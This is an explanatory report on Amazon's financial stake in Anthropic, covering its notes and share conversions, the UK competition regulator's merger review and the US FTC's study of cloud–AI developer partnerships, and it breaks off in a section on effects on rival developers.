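# Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic and the antitrust scrutiny it drew

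## What Amazon paid and what it received, 2023 to 2026

Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, resells Claude to business customers and builds AI models that compete with it. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023 and 2024 and another $4 billion that it announced in November 2024, and it has invested more since. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission both looked into the partnership. Neither found it unlawful or ruled that it was harmless. Defenders and critics disagree about whether Amazon gained influence over Anthropic without voting rights, whether the arrangement harms competition, and whether an investor like Amazon can change how a safety-focused company behaves.

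The relevant part of Amazon is its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet. By the third quarter of 2026, AWS was bringing in revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, 39.3 percent more than a year before (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

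A company that wants to build the most capable AI models needs very large numbers of specialised chips working together to train each model, and more chips to answer customers' requests once the model is on sale. It has to pay for the training before the model earns anything. Few companies own data centres on the necessary scale. The big cloud providers do, and they also have the cash to invest. By the time Anthropic went public, it had promised at least $110 billion to AWS over ten years and about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

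### The payments

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2024) describes both investments as convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares on set terms. In November 2024 the companies announced another $4 billion, which Amazon paid in instalments. A summary of Amazon's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025) lists $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and a further $1.4 billion planned for the fourth, which leaves about $1.3 billion for some other date. Amazon's own *Form 10-Q* (2026), its official report for the first quarter of 2026, states that it bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025.

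The $8 billion in most headlines about the deal is the sum Amazon invested through the first two rounds. Its total investment is now more than twice as large, and its holding is worth many times as much.

In April 2026 Amazon agreed to provide up to $25 billion more. It paid $5 billion immediately, this time for non-voting preferred stock. The other $20 billion is a financing facility, none of which Anthropic could draw at signing. Portions become available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic on schedule. If Anthropic chooses to draw them, it gives Amazon new convertible notes or, after a stock market listing, common stock. The facility expires 30 months after a listing, which would be May 2029.

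The milestones in this agreement therefore measure Amazon's progress in supplying machines, not Anthropic's research or sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 and found that Google, by contrast, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The companies redacted the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money, but the cash becomes available as Amazon's computers do, just when Anthropic has more computing to pay for. Amazon's description of the facility includes no requirement that Anthropic spend the cash at AWS, though that would be an obvious use for it.

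Amazon also obtained an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later share sales, and any amount it spent would reduce the facility. It bought $5 billion of stock in Anthropic's next funding round, Series H, in the second quarter of 2026, leaving $15 billion of the facility. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts $8 billion in notes and two $5 billion purchases of preferred stock, for a total of $18 billion by the end of June. The total was still about $18 billion when Anthropic listed in November.

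### What each side received

The CMA's decision on the first $4 billion is the clearest public description of the original deal. Anthropic got the money and a supply of computing power, with AWS as its "primary cloud provider". It agreed to build, train and run future models on two Amazon-designed chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Trainium, the more important one, is for training and running AI models and is an alternative to the Nvidia chips that dominate the field. Inferentia is for running models once they are trained. The companies also agreed to work together on later generations of both chips.

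Joint development benefits Amazon beyond the rent that Anthropic pays. A chip that nobody has used to train a leading model is hard to sell to other developers, and Anthropic's engineers can tell Amazon's designers where a chip falls short. Amazon also does not have to buy Nvidia hardware for jobs that run on Trainium. When Amazon committed the second $4 billion, Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner, which put Amazon's chips closer to the core of Anthropic's work. When the companies revised their contract in April 2026, they included obligations on how AWS chips perform, and Anthropic made the long spending commitment mentioned above.

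Amazon also got to sell Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service where customers buy access to AI models from Anthropic and other developers. A company that already has an AWS account can therefore use Claude without a separate supplier. Anthropic promised to keep offering future generations of its models there. Customers pay through Amazon, as cloud marketplaces bill them and send Anthropic what is left after fees, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). A separate licence lets Amazon use Anthropic's models in its own products and services. The investment also gave Amazon a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, a right that the British review considered.

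The CMA described the supply of computing power, the sale of Claude on Bedrock and the licence to Amazon as non-exclusive, so "primary" does not mean "only". Customers could already buy Claude through Google's cloud in 2024, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and a very large supplier to it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon also invested $15 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more of its stock.

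### How a note turns into shares

With a convertible note, Amazon lends Anthropic cash that is due back on a set date, but Amazon can choose to take shares instead of repayment. The number of shares is the sum owed divided by a conversion price. The two sides fix that price early, so the number of shares does not shrink as Anthropic becomes more valuable. If Anthropic does badly, Amazon can remain a creditor instead of converting.

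In October 2026, several of the conversion prices were still blacked out in the public contracts. Anthropic disclosed more in November, and Technopolis News (2026), in *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, reported prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note. Anthropic then sold its shares to the public at $83. At that price, $100 of notes converts into about 48 shares worth about $3,970 at the lower conversion price, or about 20 shares worth about $1,640 at the higher one.

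The final prospectus, which Anthropic filed on the day of its listing, can be used to check these prices. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter's reading of that document (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal on the eve of the listing. They were convertible into 1,840,444,962 shares, at an average of about $3.37 a share. That average falls between $2.09 and $5.05, as expected if both prices are right. It matches a split of roughly $2.2 billion of notes at the lower price and $4.0 billion at the higher, and $4.0 billion is also the size of the second round. This split is only an inference from the totals, but it makes the reported prices look sound.

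A comparison in the same newsletter shows how much the early terms were worth. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy about 313 million shares at the listing price for $26.0 billion. Amazon's $6.2 billion of notes convert into nearly six times as many shares.

Amazon has gone from lender to shareholder in stages. It exchanged some of its notes for non-voting preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025 and some more a year later. At the listing, all of its preferred stock became Class N common stock, and notes converted into another 292,768,653 Class N shares. Class N carries the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. Control of Anthropic lies with its founders and with a trust that elects most of the board. If Amazon sells a Class N share to an unconnected buyer, the share generally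 turns into Class A and gains a vote, so Amazon can get the price of a voting share for it.

Anthropic records the notes as a liability at their current value, so the liability on its books grows whenever the company becomes more valuable. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes and similar instruments, which makes the loss a poor measure of how fast the company was spending money. At the end of September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, a gap that Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, could only partly explain.

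### The holding at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Amazon then held 1,936,452,353 shares, or 14.6 percent of the company, worth about $161 billion at the $83 offering price. Some reports from the days before give 14.7 percent and $159 billion, which come from a preliminary filing that the final prospectus replaced.

Amazon also kept its unconverted notes, which could be converted into a further 1,547,676,309 shares, worth about $128 billion at $83 each. If Amazon converted all of them, it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent of Anthropic. The table compares what Amazon had paid with the value of what it held.

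| Date | Invested so far | Stock | Unconverted notes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $8 billion | $14.8 billion | $45.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $8 billion | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $18 billion | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion |
| November 19, 2026, at $83 a share | $18 billion | $161 billion | $128 billion | $289 billion |

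The first three rows are Amazon's own valuations, and the last is the number of shares multiplied by the offering price, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Amazon's additional $10 billion investment in 2026 accounts for very little of the rise, most of which reflects what other investors were willing to pay. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the March figure was based on a February funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By June, the valuation had reached $965 billion.

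Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. These gains are on paper, and Amazon has said that it is keeping its shares. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion at the IPO*, calculated that each $1 move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's shares by about $1.9 billion. The change is closer to $3.5 billion if the unconverted notes are included.

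### The 12 percent cap

Amazon did not convert all its notes at the listing because its contract lets it convert only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12 percent. The rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Room would appear if, for example, Anthropic issued new shares to others or Amazon sold some of its own. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted when they fall due. The rollover notes also protect Amazon against a collapse in the share price, because they convert at the lowest of the original price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price.

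Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic despite a 12 percent cap. Its preferred stock alone turned into about 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4 percent of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the offering. On that count, Amazon was over the cap before it converted any notes at the listing, yet it converted notes into another 293 million shares. Its stake therefore can't be fully explained by a cap that ignores stock Amazon already owns and restricts only the conversion of notes.

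So the contract probably measures the 12 percent against a larger share count. Companies often keep one that includes shares they have promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' stock options. If Amazon converted up to the limit, its 1.94 billion shares were 12 percent of about 16.1 billion. Anthropic's widest count, which also includes every share that its plans and instruments can create, is 18.1 billion, or about 16.6 billion without Amazon's own rollover notes. A base of 16.1 billion is therefore plausible, though it matches neither figure exactly. Neither Lichtenberg nor Cape Fear Advisors gives the contract's definition, and some of the stock Amazon bought may also not count towards the cap.

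Whatever the definition, the 14.6 percent and the 12 percent are almost certainly shares of different totals, and there is no sign that Amazon exceeded the cap. According to the prospectus, Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap for the listing, which implies that it could have. Amazon may therefore still choose to take up the 23.6 percent, though as things stand those shares would also carry no votes.

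## Did Amazon gain influence over Anthropic? The British merger review

In April 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether the partnership counted as a merger under UK law and, if so, how it might affect competition in the UK. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting stock, so the merger question depended on whether Amazon could influence Anthropic in some other way.

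The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, replied that the deal could not give Amazon influence over Anthropic. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists an Amazon executive as vice chairman of its board. The group pointed out that Amazon was taking a minority stake, that Anthropic would remain a separate company, and that nothing in the deal was exclusive. Anthropic had other partners and could find more, it said, and Amazon's Bedrock service sold rival models alongside Claude. CCIA wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to keep a clear distinction between buying influence and merely investing, and to treat a majority of the equity, board seats or veto rights as signs of influence. It also warned that a long inquiry would delay funding for a young company trying to compete with larger ones, and would deter investors in other start-ups.

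Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and four other civil society groups argued the opposite in a joint submission, Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). They said Big Tech companies were using deals of various legal forms to control start-ups and keep them from becoming serious competitors, and had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". In Amazon's case, they objected to Anthropic's reliance on AWS for its most important computing, its apparent obligation to use Amazon's chips, and AWS customers' early access to some Claude features. Even without an exclusivity clause, they wrote, the cost of moving to another cloud could make the arrangement exclusive in practice, and Amazon's money might discourage Anthropic from developing competing products.

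The claim about avoiding scrutiny is the weaker part of this submission. The best evidence for it is a venture capitalist's remark that buyers could now get a start-up's technology and team without regulators' approval, but the remark was about Microsoft, which had hired most of the staff of another AI developer, Inflection. Anthropic kept its staff and went on developing its own models. On the law, the civil society groups were closer to the CMA's position than CCIA was. The CMA's guidance treats supply relationships, consultancy and financial dependence as possible sources of influence, along with votes and board seats.

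### The legal test

UK law does not require companies to notify the CMA of a merger. CMA staff identified this partnership themselves and wrote to Amazon on April 8, 2024. The CMA invited comments from April 24 to May 9. The CMA (2024) began its formal inquiry on August 8, with a first-phase deadline of October 4. It announced its decision on September 27 and published the full text of the decision on October 17.

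The CMA can judge a deal's effect on competition only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation". A deal must meet all three conditions in the Enterprise Act 2002 to create one.

First, two enterprises must cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control. A majority of the votes gives control, but the lowest level that counts is material influence. A company has this when it can materially affect another's policy in the marketplace, including the other's strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The CMA looks at the whole relationship and gives more weight to substance than to legal form, so there is no fixed percentage of shares below which it rules out material influence.

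The second condition is about size. In 2024 a deal met it if the target's UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the two companies together accounted for at least 25 percent of the UK supply of some good or service. As the law firm Walker Morris explains, both companies had to supply that good or service. Amazon's large cloud business therefore did not count toward the 25 percent, because Anthropic does not rent out computing power. Both companies did develop AI models, including Amazon's Titan family, but CCIA counted more than 300 such models from all developers and thought a combined share of 25 percent implausible.

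The third condition is a time limit. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from notification of the material facts, whichever is later.

The partnership was too small to qualify for review under British merger law. The Competition and Markets Authority found that Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. It also considered several descriptions of what the companies supplied and several ways of measuring their shares, using data from both companies and others, and found no basis for concluding that their combined share reached 25 percent.

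### Amazon's rights and the question left open

Amazon told the CMA on April 18, 2024 that its investment gave it the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management and to raise concerns about significant business issues. At the companies' request, the CMA removed further details from the published decision, including examples of those issues, something else Anthropic had agreed to do, and all of a third item. It also removed the percentage of Anthropic's computing power bought from AWS in 2023, which would have been the most useful number for judging how dependent Anthropic was.

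The summary that the Competition and Markets Authority released on September 27 included Amazon's "right of first notification" of any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that Amazon would have time to make a counteroffer. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, reported it at the time. The full text of October 17 has a gap in the same place, so the right is public only because it appeared in the earlier summary. It is not a veto, since Anthropic could still accept another offer, but a rival bidder who expected Amazon to respond might decide not to bid.

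In an earlier decision on Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, the CMA explained that a contract to supply computing power or distribute a developer's models can confer material influence if the developer becomes so dependent on its partner that the partner can shape its commercial policy. The CMA repeated this in the Amazon decision and added that Amazon's consultation and advice rights could also contribute. Amazon maintained throughout that it had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA did not decide whether it did, because the partnership had already failed the size condition.

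For that reason "cleared" is a misleading word for the result, although many reports used it, including ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. The official notice, CMA's *Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ* (2024), is labelled "Found Not to Qualify", and the CMA limited its conclusion to "the information currently available to it". PYMNTS's headline, *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*, is wrong because the CMA never reached the question of competition. Amazon was more accurate when it welcomed the CMA's acknowledgement of "its lack of jurisdiction", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

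The decision also covers only Amazon's first $4 billion. About two months after the decision, Amazon committed another $4 billion and AWS became Anthropic's primary training partner. Both changes would have strengthened the argument that Anthropic depended on Amazon.

### The decision on Google

The CMA did decide whether Google, Anthropic's other big investor, had gained influence over the company. It opened a formal inquiry into their partnership on October 24, 2024 and closed it on November 19, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). Google also held non-voting stock and convertible notes, supplied computing power, distributed Claude and had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management.

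The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) follows the opposite order of reasoning from the Amazon decision. The CMA concluded that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, so it did not need to decide whether the two companies together had a 25 percent share of the supply of any product or service in the UK. That question might have been closer than it was for Amazon, because Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were two of the world's leading model families.

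The CMA reached its conclusion about influence partly because Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests in Anthropic's strategy might differ from Google's. Anthropic bought computing power from more than one supplier, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. The supply and funding contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for its actions. The CMA also read many internal documents, which showed frequent contact between the companies, mostly on technical matters. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

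Some of this reasoning would help Amazon too, since its stake also carries no votes and Google is a counterweight to it. The argument about computing power is harder to transfer. The CMA reasoned that Anthropic did not depend on Google partly because Amazon was its primary cloud provider, which leaves open whether Anthropic depended on Amazon. The CMA published no finding on whether Anthropic deferred to Amazon. CCIA's point about exclusivity would not have settled the matter either, because the CMA noted in the Google decision that a non-exclusive contract is "not in itself a bar" to material influence.

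Anthropic's public statements reflected the difference between the two decisions. In September it welcomed the end of the Amazon review "without further action". In November it could cite the CMA's conclusion that Google did not have material influence over the company, as the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

### Would the partnership qualify today?

The UK changed its size tests for merger review on January 1, 2025. The new tests do not apply to deals completed before that date, but Amazon invested most of its money after it. The table combines summaries by the law firms BCLP, Norton Rose Fulbright and Walker Morris with an estimate of how a new Amazon investment in Anthropic would fare.

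| Test | Until the end of 2024 | Since January 1, 2025 | Would a new Amazon deal pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's UK turnover | Over £70 million | Over £100 million | Possibly on 2025 revenue, almost certainly on 2026 revenue |
| Combined UK share of supply | At least 25 percent | At least 25 percent, and one company has UK turnover over £10 million | Unclear |
| Hybrid test | Did not exist | One company has at least 33 percent of a UK supply and UK turnover over £350 million; the other has a UK link | Probably |

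The turnover test's £100 million threshold is about $132 million at the exchange rate in Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*, from October 2026. The quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to $33.2 billion in revenue for the first three quarters of 2026. Anthropic would pass the test if only 0.4 percent of that revenue came from the UK.

However, the test uses the last completed financial year, which for a deal made in 2026 is 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and by December its annualized revenue was about $9 billion. If quarterly revenue did not fall in between, the total for 2025 was between $2.4 billion and $9 billion, and Anthropic would have needed between about 1.5 and 5.6 percent of it to come from the UK to pass the test. It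 may well have reached that share, but this isn't certain. From January 2027 the relevant year will be 2026, and Anthropic would very likely pass.

The hybrid test may make this calculation unnecessary. Sidley (2025) explains that the CMA's revised guidance no longer requires the two companies' activities to overlap. Amazon's share of the UK cloud market, which was irrelevant in 2024, could now count on its own if it is at least 33 percent. CCIA conceded in 2024 that AWS might have more than 25 percent of public cloud services. Amazon would also need UK turnover above £350 million, less than 0.1 percent of its worldwide revenue in 2023. Anthropic would need only a link to the UK, such as customers there.

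The four-month time limit is now the bigger obstacle. Amazon made its $5 billion investment on April 20, 2026, and Anthropic announced the funding round that included Amazon's next $5 billion on May 28, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Four months from those dates is August 20 and September 28, so both deals, considered separately, are probably out of time, as are the earlier ones.

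There is one possible exception, because the four-month period starts only when the material facts are known, and parts of these agreements can stay private for a long time. Google first obtained rights in a side letter with Anthropic in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, through the Amazon inquiry. Anthropic filed contracts with its S-1 in October 2026. If they revealed something material about Amazon's rights for the first time, the CMA could argue that the four months began then. That argument would be harder to make about the investments themselves, which the companies had announced publicly.

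The CMA has until March 19, 2027 to examine the conversion of some of Amazon's notes at the listing on November 19. But the conversion gave Amazon more non-voting stock in place of debt, so it is hard to see how it added much influence. New instalments from Amazon's financing facility might be a better basis for a review. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans unless a company follows a particular policy. Amazon has some power of this kind, because the remaining $15 billion becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic could probably manage without the facility, since it raised $65 billion in its May funding round alone, but Amazon's supply of computing power would be harder to replace.

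The CMA appears not to have opened an inquiry into any of Amazon's investments after the first $4 billion.

The test for influence may also change. The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended assessment of material influence with a closed list of factors. The consultation closed on March 31, 2026, and the government had not published the outcome when it last updated the consultation page. The CMA's response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, supports "the vast majority" of the package. The proposed list, as Conventus Law summarises it, includes votes, board seats, vetoes, access to confidential strategic information and "commercial, financial, or consultancy arrangements". A cloud contract, a loan or a right to advise management could therefore still count as a source of influence.

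## Does the deal harm competition? The American study

Amazon argues that its money helps a new competitor enter a field that only very rich companies can afford. When the US Federal Trade Commission announced its findings in January 2025, Lina Khan, then its chair, said such partnerships could tie developers to one supplier, "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose confidential information, all at the expense of fair competition.

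Amazon and Khan could both be right, because a deal could strengthen one challenger and still make it harder for others to compete. Amazon's argument is about whether Anthropic can compete with Google and OpenAI. Khan was also worried about Anthropic's freedom to leave Amazon, and about developers without such a backer.

### What the FTC studied

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to supply documents and answer questions without bringing a case against them. In January 2024 it sent orders to Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Khan wanted to know whether the cloud providers required cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

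The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* on January 17, 2025. Staff found that the partnerships generally included commitments to spend on the investor's cloud. Their clearest examples of a board role and an exclusive cloud contract came from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

The staff wrote that their work was not "a formal legal or economic analysis" and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from other companies, such as rival developers. To protect trade secrets, they attributed many findings only to "at least one" partnership or an unnamed cloud provider. For example, one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. This would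 be an important restriction if the developer was Anthropic, but the staff did not identify the company.

All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from its section on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But he also thought that AI might be the biggest threat yet to the dominance of the large technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not blunt that threat by controlling AI developers.

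In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his objections but valued the new detail about how the deals worked. She suggested the FTC might later examine whether contracts between these companies could lead to restrictions on free speech.

Ferguson's criticism is strongest where the staff discussed effects on companies outside the partnerships, because the staff had no evidence from those companies. It is weaker against their account of switching costs, which is based on contract terms and how the chips work.

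Ferguson became FTC chair three days after the report came out. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the agency's enforcement priorities. The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI concerns safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A private lawsuit filed that year concerns an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development, so neither is about Amazon's investment.

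### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Anthropic's September 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports that the FTC staff cited. Amazon was investing the same amount. The staff called this "circular spending." Amazon gives Anthropic cash, Anthropic uses it to rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon ends up with both the revenue and its claim on Anthropic.

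This makes the investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs AWS $70 to supply computing it sells for $100. Amazon would then spend $2.8 billion to supply $4 billion of computing, and would receive $4 billion of Anthropic's notes in return. An investment fund without data centres would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same notes. Cloud providers can therefore afford to outbid other investors for a stake in an AI developer, as long as the developer would not have bought the computing anyway.

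The cloud providers also take less risk. One unnamed provider wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. The staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although at least one company had said publicly that the two were separate decisions.

For Amazon, the 2026 agreements are better evidence of a link than these anonymous documents. In April 2026, Amazon and Anthropic signed a new cloud contract and Amazon agreed to provide more financing, most of which becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

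The new contract commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, so Anthropic has promised to spend about $6 for every dollar it received. In 2023 the ratio was one to one. Even if Anthropic drew the remaining $15 billion of Amazon's financing, Amazon's money would cover only 30 percent of the commitment, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors.

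"Circular" therefore describes the first deal well but not the present one, because most of the money that Anthropic owes AWS did not originate at Amazon. The size and length of the commitment now matter more for competition than the source of the first few billion dollars.

People also worry about circular financing for reasons that have little to do with competition. If AI companies' revenue depends on their suppliers' investments, a downturn could hit both at once. AWS's finance chief has defended the spending as sustainable because it is driving meaningful innovation, according to Axios' *Technology* (2026). The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) covers the risk to workers and retirement savings, including the savings of people who own no AI stocks.

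### The cost of leaving AWS

If Anthropic spends less than the $110 billion minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference. According to a newsletter's reading of the amended S-1 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it.

Such a contract makes it hard for another cloud provider to win the business. If a competitor offered Anthropic the same computing at half Amazon's price in 2030, Anthropic would still owe Amazon a minimum of about $11 billion a year on average. Moving the work covered by that minimum would mean paying both companies, so even half price would be too expensive. The competitor would have a fair chance only at work beyond the minimum. There is plenty of that, because $11 billion is a little over a quarter of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing and infrastructure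 in the third quarter of 2026.

If Anthropic left AWS, its engineers would also have to rewrite the software that works directly with Amazon's chips. AI models run on chips through software written for that type of chip. Amazon's version, Neuron, works only with Trainium and Inferentia, chips that customers can use only through AWS. The FTC staff quoted a press report that moving to Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds or lease its own data centres. They also noted that cloud providers may charge for moving large amounts of data out.

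Switching cloud providers can take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Anthropic now has more to move than OpenAI did then. Since the FTC study, Amazon has built Project Rainier, a very large cluster of Trainium chips, for Anthropic.

But Anthropic has not had to choose between Amazon and other suppliers. These are its minimum commitments to the three biggest cloud providers, as Sean lists them:

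| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic has promised to spend more with Google than with Amazon, and over a shorter period. It also plans to use more of Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which the table leaves out. The minimum it has promised Amazon is about an eighth of the $895.4 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure in total. So the fear that Trainium would keep Anthropic from using other clouds has not come true, at least not to the extent of preventing enormous contracts with Amazon's competitors.

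Even with three suppliers, Anthropic cannot easily leave any one of them. It can give new business to whichever provider makes the best offer, but it owes each of them a minimum regardless. Amazon's exit terms are also stricter than Microsoft's, since Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Google and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic and sell competing AI products. Using them keeps Anthropic from depending on Amazon alone, but it still depends on large technology companies.

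Anthropic is in a stronger position financially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total it has raised at $141 billion, about eight times what Amazon has invested, with $131 billion still on hand. Amazon also has something to lose, because Anthropic's commitment is about 19 percent of all the services that AWS customers had contracted for but not yet received at the end of September.

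### Sales through the cloud providers

Anthropic also relies on the cloud providers to reach customers. Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces together accounted for about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

The 44 percent figure also overstates how much of Anthropic's income comes this way. Anthropic includes the full price customers pay in its revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

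That cut appears to be large. Fees to the cloud providers rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they must have totaled at least that much. If marketplaces brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in that period, their sales were about $7.2 billion, and the providers kept more than a third. After fees, marketplaces would account for about a third of Anthropic's revenue instead of 44 percent. This estimate is rough because the marketplace share for the first half may have been different.

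The FTC staff treated this kind of distribution as a benefit to developers, and it probably has helped Anthropic grow. But a company that sells this much through its investors would stand to lose sales if it fell out with them, even if it could get its computing elsewhere.

### What Amazon can learn about Anthropic

A cloud provider that hosts a developer's models can see how customers use them, and the FTC staff worried that providers could use information from their partnerships with developers to build competing products. Amazon can see which models customers choose on Bedrock, where it sells its own models alongside Claude. It also designs chips with Anthropic's help.

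According to documents the staff quoted, one cloud provider could see how many customers bought directly from its partner, along with weekly revenue trends. One compared its partnership to a crystal ball that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need in future. Another planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. The staff did not say whether Amazon was the provider in any of these examples.

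Amazon has legitimate reasons to want some of this information. It needs to know how much computing Anthropic expects to use so that it can build the right data centres, and what is wrong with Trainium so that it can improve the chip. Whether the sharing harms competition depends largely on whether the information stays with the people who need it for that work or also reaches those who develop Nova, Amazon's own family of models. The FTC staff published nothing that shows which of these happens at Amazon.

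Anthropic itself warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms and may learn things that help their own competing efforts, Lichtenberg reports. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon has misused anything. But it does confirm that the concern applies to Anthropic's partners and was not just speculation by FTC staff.

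### Chips and engineers for other developers

Khan's claim that partnerships could deprive start-ups of key inputs is harder to test, because it concerns companies that the FTC did not question.

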